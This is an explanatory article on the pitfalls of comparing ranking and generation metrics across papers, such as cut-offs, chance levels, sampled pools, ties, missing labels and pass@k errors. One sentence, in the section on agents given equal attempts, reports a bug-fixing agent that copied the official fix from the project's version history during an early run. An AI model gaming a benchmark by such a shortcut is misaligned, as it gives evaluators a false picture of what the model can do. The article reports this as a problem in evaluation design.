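A team choosing a tool can rarely test every option on its own developers, so it usually starts from published scores. One tool may score higher than another because it is better, or because its evaluation used a different cut-off, a different definition of the metric, a smaller candidate pool or easier test data.

### Different cut-offs

Tools that recommend code reviewers rank a project's members by how well suited they are to review a given change. Lipčák and Rossi (2018), in *A Large-Scale Study on Source Code Reviewer Recommendation*, tested two such tools on about 293,000 changes from 51 projects and tried to compare their results with earlier ones. Some earlier papers reported the hit rate at 5, some the hit rate at 10 and some MRR, and one reported only precision, recall and a combination of the two.

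One of the tools, RevFinder, recommends people who have reviewed files in similar locations. Its hit rate at 10 over all 51 projects was 87.39%. An earlier tool, CoreDevRec, had a published hit rate at 5 of 87.82% on five GitHub projects. These two scores can't be compared directly because they use different values of k. On the 37 GitHub projects in the study, RevFinder's hit rate at 5 was 83.08%.

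Results at different cut-offs can sometimes be compared. The hit rate can't fall as k grows, so if one tool scores higher at k = 5 than another does at k = 10 on the same data, it is better at both cut-offs. If the tool with the longer list scores higher, the two scores don't show which tool is better at either cut-off.

The data also differ here, which matters at least as much. RevFinder's hit rate at 10 was 79.40% on the 14 projects that use Gerrit, another code-review platform, which implies about 90% on the GitHub projects. Part of the reason may be that changes on GitHub have more reviewers on average, and a tool scores a hit if it names any one of them.

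MRR is less sensitive to its cut-off. *MS MARCO* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) describes two leaderboards for web search data, one scored by MRR@10 and the other by MRR@100. For a given system and dataset, raising the cut-off from 10 to 100 adds at most 1/11 to the reciprocal rank of each instance with no correct result in the first ten. If the hit rate at 10 is 0.9, the two scores differ by at most 0.1 / 11, or about 0.009.

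### Different definitions and test conditions

A paper's description of a measure can contradict its formula. *Graph Collaborative Attention Network for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes MRR as the reciprocal of the average rank, but gives the usual formula, which averages the reciprocals. In the earlier example, with the correct answer first for half the instances and 100th for the rest, the formula gives 0.505 and the description gives 0.020. Hoyt and colleagues treat the reciprocal of the average rank as a separate measure, the inverse mean rank. When the description and formula disagree, the evaluation code is the only reliable way to tell which measure was computed.

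Separate names for the hit rate and fractional recall would remove most of the confusion between them in reports of recall at k. In *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, Velev and Spitz (2026) use "recall" only for fractional recall and "success" for the hit rate.

Velev and Spitz show that scores can differ even when the measure, the cut-off and the name of the dataset are the same. They reran 33 search methods on seven datasets, using settings that anyone could reconstruct from public documentation. Of the papers that introduced these methods, 67% had reused scores from earlier work, typically from different set-ups. Of the 109 scores that Velev and Spitz could compare with published ones, 33 differed by at least two standard errors (the typical variation that comes from the choice of test queries). Twenty were at least three standard errors below the published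 scores, and five were at least three above.

When Velev and Spitz reran SimLM on MS MARCO, its MRR@10 was 0.342, which is 0.069 below the published figure. The published score would have put SimLM first among the 33 methods, but the new one put it thirteenth. Velev and Spitz suspect that some earlier researchers used a version of the dataset that includes document titles, which tends to raise scores. They may also have tested a different version of the model. The rerun therefore shows that the published score shouldn't be compared with scores from another set-up, but not that it was wrong.

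The collection a tool retrieves from matters in the same way. Heumüller and Ortmeier report that RevCom, which reuses past review comments, had a BLEU-4 score of 14.84% at k = 1 when it searched comments from the same project and 8.30% when it searched comments from other projects.

Even under identical conditions, a narrow lead may come from the particular test queries. Craswell and colleagues redrew the set of queries at random 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and ranked the systems on each version. The top system on the passage leaderboard stayed first in 72.7% of the draws and never fell below third. The fourth-place system stayed fourth in 47.0%.

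### The size of the candidate pool

A model that ranks a fixed pool gets some instances right by luck. Suppose that the pool has n candidates, that one of them is correct and that their order is random. The correct candidate is then equally likely to be in any of the n positions, so it is among the first k with probability k/n:

chance level of the hit rate at k = k / n

Its reciprocal rank is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/n, each with probability 1/n. Therefore:

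chance level of MRR = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n) / n

In the evaluation of CORE, a tool that recommends past review comments, each pool had 50 comments, one of them correct. The table compares the chance levels with the scores that Siow and colleagues reported for CORE and two older baselines.

| Measure | Random order | TF-IDF+LR | DeepMem | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at 1 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.113 |
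| Recall at 3 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 0.247 |
| Recall at 5 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.333 |
| Recall at 10 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.482 |
| MRR | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.234 |

TF-IDF+LR is no better than a random order, and DeepMem is slightly better. With 14,315 test changes, random variation typically moves the hit rate at 10 by about 0.003. DeepMem's hit rate is 0.008 higher than a random order's, so it puts the right comment among the first ten for eight more code changes in a thousand.

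Siow and colleagues report that CORE's recall at 1 was 438.1% higher than DeepMem's. DeepMem was practically at chance, so this is close to CORE's gain over a random order, which would be 465%. The percentage also depends heavily on k. At k = 10, where chance recall is ten times as high, CORE's gain over DeepMem is 131%.

They do not mention chance levels, and they take the TF-IDF+LR result as a sign that deep learning better captures the match between code and comments. But the design of TF-IDF+LR is enough to explain its result. The method describes the code and the comment by the words they contain, joins the two descriptions, and applies logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. The total is one amount for the code plus another for the comment. For a given change, the amount for the code is the same for all 50 comments, so the order of the comments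 does not depend on the change, no matter how much training data is used.

CORE's scores are well above chance, so it did learn something, but the study gives no evidence that it beats a competent alternative. This weakness is common in the field. Heumüller and Ortmeier found that 15 of the 24 approaches they surveyed used only black-box models as baselines, and they recommend adding at least one that people can understand. A random order is the one that needs the least computation, because its score can be calculated with a formula.

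The chance level of the hit rate also rises with the number of correct candidates. If m of the n candidates are correct, the formula becomes:

chance level of the hit rate at k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

With 50 candidates in random order, the expected hit rate at 5 is 0.35 when four candidates are correct and 0.10 when only one is. Expected fractional recall is k/n, or 0.10, in both cases, because a random order puts that share of the correct items in the first k on average, however many there are.

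### Scores adjusted for chance

Hoyt and colleagues propose correcting scores for the chance level so that researchers can compare results on datasets of different sizes. They work on knowledge-graph completion, where a test question might ask for the capital of a country and the model ranks every entity in the database (every person, place or other thing) as a possible answer. One of their datasets has 14 entities, which gives MRR a chance level of 0.23. The largest has about 40,000, which gives a chance level of 0.0003.

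Their adjusted index sets chance to 0 and a perfect score to 1:

adjusted score = (score − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

Applying this adjustment to the hit rate at 10 in the table above gives 0.35 for CORE and 0.01 for DeepMem, which shows the difference better than the unadjusted 0.482 and 0.208. In a test of four models on four datasets, Hoyt and colleagues found that MRR fell as the datasets grew and that adjusted MRR did not, apart from erratic values on the smallest dataset. The model TuckER had a higher MRR on the dataset with 14 entities than on the much larger WN18-RR, but the adjustment reversed that order.

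The adjustment removes the effect of luck, but a larger pool still makes the task harder for a model that is better than chance. For example, a model might always score the correct answer above 90% of the wrong ones. In a pool of 50, the correct answer then ranks about sixth, so the hit rate at 10 is 1. In a pool of 10,000, it ranks about 1,000th, so the hit rate at 10 is 0. The adjusted scores are also 1 and about 0, although the model is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in both pools.

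Hoyt and colleagues also propose a z-score, which divides a score's distance from chance by its standard deviation under random ordering. For the hit rate at 10, the z-score is about 84 for CORE and 2.4 for DeepMem. They use z-scores to compare results between datasets, but a z-score grows with the number of test instances as well as with the quality of the model. With a quarter of the test changes, the same hit rates would have z-scores of about 42 and 1.2. The z-score therefore measures how certain we can be that a model beats chance, and the adjusted index is a better measure of how much the model beats it by.

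### Sampled pools

Ranking every candidate can be slow, so evaluators often rank the correct one against a small random sample of wrong ones. Hoyt and colleagues mention a test with 1,001 candidates per question, drawn from a knowledge graph of about 80 million entities. The practice is also common in research on recommender systems.

According to *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022), Krichene and Rendle showed in 2020 that recall, precision and most other common measures at a cut-off are inconsistent between the sample and the full collection. They advised researchers to avoid sampling if possible. Two more fictional models, J and L, show how sampling can reverse the order of two systems.

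Models J and L both rank 10,000 items, and each instance has one correct item. Model J ranks it first on 10% of the instances and in position 5,000 on the rest. Model L always ranks it in position 101. A user who looks at the top ten items finds the correct one on 10% of the instances with J and never with L.

Suppose an evaluator ranks the correct item against 99 wrong items drawn at random. Only about one of the 100 wrong items that L ranks above the correct one gets into the sample, so the correct item is almost always near the top of the sampled list.

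| Measure | J, all items | L, all items | J, sampled | L, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate at 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Hit rate at 10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| MRR | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.99 |

AUC is the share of wrong items that rank below the correct one. A random sample doesn't change this share on average, so Krichene and Rendle's criticism does not apply to AUC. But AUC is higher for model L even on the full list, so it is a poor measure for users who see only the first ten items.

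Tests on real systems support the warning, though not in every case. *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) found that sampling changed the order of recommenders more than other experimental choices, such as how to split the data, and that results from larger samples agreed better with those from the full collection. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies* (2021) summarizes two earlier tests on the same film-rating data. The order of three models depended on the evaluation method in one test, while two models kept their order in the other.

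Researchers have since developed formulas that estimate full-collection scores from samples, and *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2024) adds a method that adapts the sampling as it goes. But no formula can fully recover the information a sample leaves out. With 100 items sampled from 10,000, each position in the sample corresponds to about 100 positions in the full list, and much smaller differences matter to a user who reads ten items.

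CORE's pools of 50 were also random samples. If 1% of the other comments score higher than the reviewer's comment, the reviewer's comment would still rank first among 50 in 61% of draws. In the full collection of 57,260 comments, it would rank about 570th, where no developer would see it. CORE's recall at 1 of 0.113 therefore doesn't mean that its top suggestion would be the reviewer's comment for 11.3% of code changes in practice.

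### Ties, duplicates and missing labels

When a model gives several candidates the same score, the evaluation code decides their order. In the extreme case, a broken model gives every candidate the same score. Its MRR is then a perfect 1 if the code puts the correct candidate first, and 1/n if the code puts it last, where n is the number of candidates.

Breaking ties at random is fair because the broken model then scores at chance. Giving tied candidates their average position instead can produce a different result. Suppose the correct candidate ties with nine others at the top of the list. A random order gives an expected hit rate at 5 of 0.5 and an expected reciprocal rank of 0.29. The average position is 5.5, which counts as a miss at k = 5 and has a reciprocal rank of 0.18.

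Scores also depend on whether the evaluator removes duplicates. If a tool writes the same wrong comment three times and then a correct one, the reciprocal rank is 1/4, or 1/2 if repeated comments are removed first. Removing them is reasonable if the real tool would do so too. In some search datasets, the query is itself one of the documents, and a good search method will rank it first, which moves every other result down one position. Velev and Spitz exclude such matches for one of their datasets, as is common practice.

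Knowledge graphs often record several true answers to one question. Suppose a test question asks in which science Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize, and the expected answer is chemistry. A model that ranks physics first and chemistry second has a reciprocal rank of 0.5, although physics is also correct. As Hoyt and colleagues explain, many evaluators therefore remove the other known answers before ranking the expected one, which is called *filtered* ranking. Here it raises the reciprocal rank to 1. Filtered and unfiltered scores are not comparable. Filtering also changes the chance level, because it shrinks the pool more for some questions than for others.

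Filtering works only for recorded answers. Most knowledge graphs are incomplete, so a model can lose credit for predicting a true fact that is missing from the graph. Search data has the same problem. According to Craswell and colleagues, MS MARCO has roughly one labeled answer per query, while TREC judges label many documents per query on a four-point scale.

Adding missing labels can raise the hit rate and MRR but never lower them, because the rank of the first correct candidate can only improve or stay the same. If two systems are tested on different datasets, a higher hit rate on the more thoroughly labeled one is therefore no evidence of a better system. Adding labels can, however, lower fractional recall. If the one labeled answer is among the first ten candidates and a judge then finds a second correct answer further down, fractional recall at 10 falls from 1 to 0.5.

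Sparse labeling could also favor some systems over others, since a model might learn the habits of the people who labeled the data. Craswell and colleagues found that models trained on the sparse MS MARCO labels still did much better than older methods under TREC's fuller judgments. This is good evidence that the models' gains were not just an effect of the sparse labels, but scores from the two sets of judgments are still not interchangeable.

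### Generated candidates

When a model generates its candidates instead of choosing them from a fixed pool, its score depends on how the researchers ran it. Two pass@k scores are comparable only if the decoding method (such as beam search or sampling) and the temperature match, or if each developer chose the best settings for that k.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, report most of what a reader would need to compare their results with others. They tested 15 versions of three language models on 100 competition mathematics problems. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, choosing each token from the most probable ones that together made up 95% of the probability. Answers could be up to 16,384 tokens long for two of the models and 4,096 for the third, which can't handle longer texts. A shorter limit cuts off some solutions before they reach an answer, so it could explain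 part of any gap between the third model and the others.

Their pass@224, however, combines attempts at different versions of each problem. The 224 attempts include 48 at the original text, 48 across three paraphrases, 48 across three versions with different numbers and 80 across translations into five languages. The model passes if any attempt is correct for the version it was given. Li and colleagues call this a stronger test than repeating one prompt. It tests whether a model can cope with new wording, but a model can pass by solving a single easy version. The score is therefore not comparable with a pass@224 from one prompt.

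#### Counting tests as attempts

The pass@k estimator takes n samples, of which c are correct. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in which the evaluator sets n to the number of tests and c to the number of tests passed. If one program passes 4 of its 10 tests and another passes 2 of its 5, the estimator at k = 5 gives 0.976 and 1.000. But neither program works, and a single attempt at each problem can't give an estimate for k = 5. The tests are also not independent attempts, because one bug can make many of them fail.

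In a simulation with three artificial agents, the error raised scores by 0.85 to 0.97. One agent's pass@5 came out as 0.965 when the correct value was 0. The size of this effect depends on how Jiang and colleagues built the simulation, and the faulty code was in their own benchmark. They write that the error is current practice but don't show that other benchmarks contain it. Readers can check for the error by finding out what n stands for.

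A coding agent run once on each of five real programming tasks passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one task. In one failed attempt, it passed all 644 tests of features that already worked but failed both tests for the requested change. Five tasks are too few to estimate the typical gap between the share of tests passed and the share of tasks solved, but this attempt shows why the first can't stand in for the second.

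Jiang and colleagues call the correct calculation "reliability@k", but it is the ordinary pass@k. The new name is misleading because an agent that succeeds in only one attempt out of three has a high "reliability@10".

In another of their tests, two agents used the same model and differed only in the name the instructions gave them. The agents scored 0.988 and 0.793 on pass@5, a gap of about two tasks in ten, which suggests that small details of the prompt may matter a lot.

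#### Attempts by different agents

Some researchers combine several agents and count a task as solved if any of them solves it. This is a best-of-k score in which each candidate comes from a different agent. Two agents together solve more tasks than either does alone, unless one solves nothing that the other misses, so the fair comparison is with two attempts by the better agent.

Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, define a measure for this purpose, which they write as pass with a subscript X. If each agent attempts a task n times and agent i succeeds c(i) times, the estimate for k agents is:

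cross-agent pass@k = 1 − [(n − c(1)) × (n − c(2)) × ... × (n − c(k))] / n^k

If one agent solves a task in one of three runs and another solves it in two of three, there are nine ways to pair their runs. Both runs fail in two of these pairs, so the estimated probability that at least one run succeeds is 7/9, or 0.78.

A study compared two agents that fix bugs in existing software. One could run any shell command, and the other had a debugger, which pauses a program so that the agent can inspect its values. Each agent attempted 500 tasks three times with each of two language models. The table gives the share of tasks solved in at least one of two attempts.

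| Language model | Shell agent twice | Debugger agent twice | One attempt by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.7% | 47.8% | 60.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 62.7% | 55.9% | 60.3% |

When each agent ran once, the debugger agent appeared to solve problems that the shell agent could not, but the shell agent solved most of them in another run. Magnuson and colleagues conclude that a second attempt by the shell agent is worth more than an attempt by the debugger agent. They point to an earlier study that ran each system once and credited a debugging tool with solving 33 tasks that no rival had solved.

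Agents given the same number of attempts don't always use the same number of tokens. With GPT-OSS-120B, the debugger agent used about twice as many tokens per solved task as the shell agent, so a comparison at equal token use would favor the shell agent even more.

The test environment has to match as well. In an early run, the shell agent copied the official fix from the project's version history, and the researchers then removed the history. They also kept known faulty tasks in the benchmark and counted them as failures. A study that dropped these tasks would report higher scores for the same agent.

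### Which values of k to report

Heumüller and Ortmeier counted 48 pairings of task and measure in 24 studies, which shows how far researchers in one field are from agreeing on what to evaluate and how. Only three datasets were used by more than one research group, and papers often omitted details needed to reproduce a score.

The survey recommends using established measures and common implementations, and reporting results for at least k = 1 and k = 10. These two cut-offs are a sensible minimum because k = 1 suits tools that show one suggestion, k = 10 is already common, and reporting both would let readers compare any two papers that used the same data.

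But hit rates at only two cut-offs leave a lot out. For the fictional models from the first section, the hit rates at 1 and 10 show that B overtakes A somewhere in between, but not that this happens at k = 4, which a team that shows five comments needs to know. For CORE, the hit rates at 1 and 10 limit the MRR only to between 0.160 and 0.345, while all four published cut-offs narrow the range to between 0.200 and 0.273.

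Comparing models at a single value of k can also miss a difference between them. In Magnuson and colleagues' tests, the shell agent had a pass@1 of 56.7% with both GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Ultra. With three attempts, it solved 68.8% of the tasks at least once with GPT-OSS-120B and 65.4% with Nemotron-3-Ultra. It solved 44.8% of the tasks all three times with GPT-OSS-120B and 47.4% with Nemotron-3-Ultra. GPT-OSS-120B is therefore the better choice if someone can check the results, and Nemotron-3-Ultra is better if nobody can.

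A large k can hide differences between models because they can all reach the maximum score. On the 40 easier problems in Li and colleagues' study, the smallest Qwen3 model had a pass@224 of 100% both before and after training meant to improve its reasoning. On the 60 harder problems, the same training raised its pass@224 from 47% to 90%.

In the same study, the ranking of two versions of the DeepSeek-Math model on the easier problems depended on k. The version trained by reinforcement learning had the higher pass@1, but the version trained on another model's worked solutions had the higher pass@224, at 98% to 95%, a difference of one problem out of 40. Plotting pass@k against k shows where two models cross, but the curves need error bars to show whether the crossing is more than noise.

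Reporting results for every k, up to the largest one tested, usually takes no extra work. An evaluator who has computed the hit rate at 10 for a ranked list already has the data to compute it at 1 to 9. For random samples, the counts of attempts and successes give pass@k for every k up to the number of samples. It takes more work only when people have to judge the candidates, since each additional position means more reading.

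The best solution is to publish the results for each instance. From the position of the first correct candidate, anyone can compute the hit rate and MRR at any cut-off. For random samples, the number of attempts and successes on each problem does the same for pass@k. The paper itself can then print the scores at k = 1 and k = 10, and researchers who report a score at k should also state:

- the formula and every cut-off, including how they score an instance with no correct candidate
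- how they decided that a candidate is correct, and how many correct answers each instance has
- the number of test instances, where they come from and the standard error of the score
- for a fixed pool, its size, whether it is a sample, the chance level, and how they treated ties, duplicates and other known answers
- for generated candidates, the model version, prompt, decoding method, temperature, length limit, number of samples and computing cost
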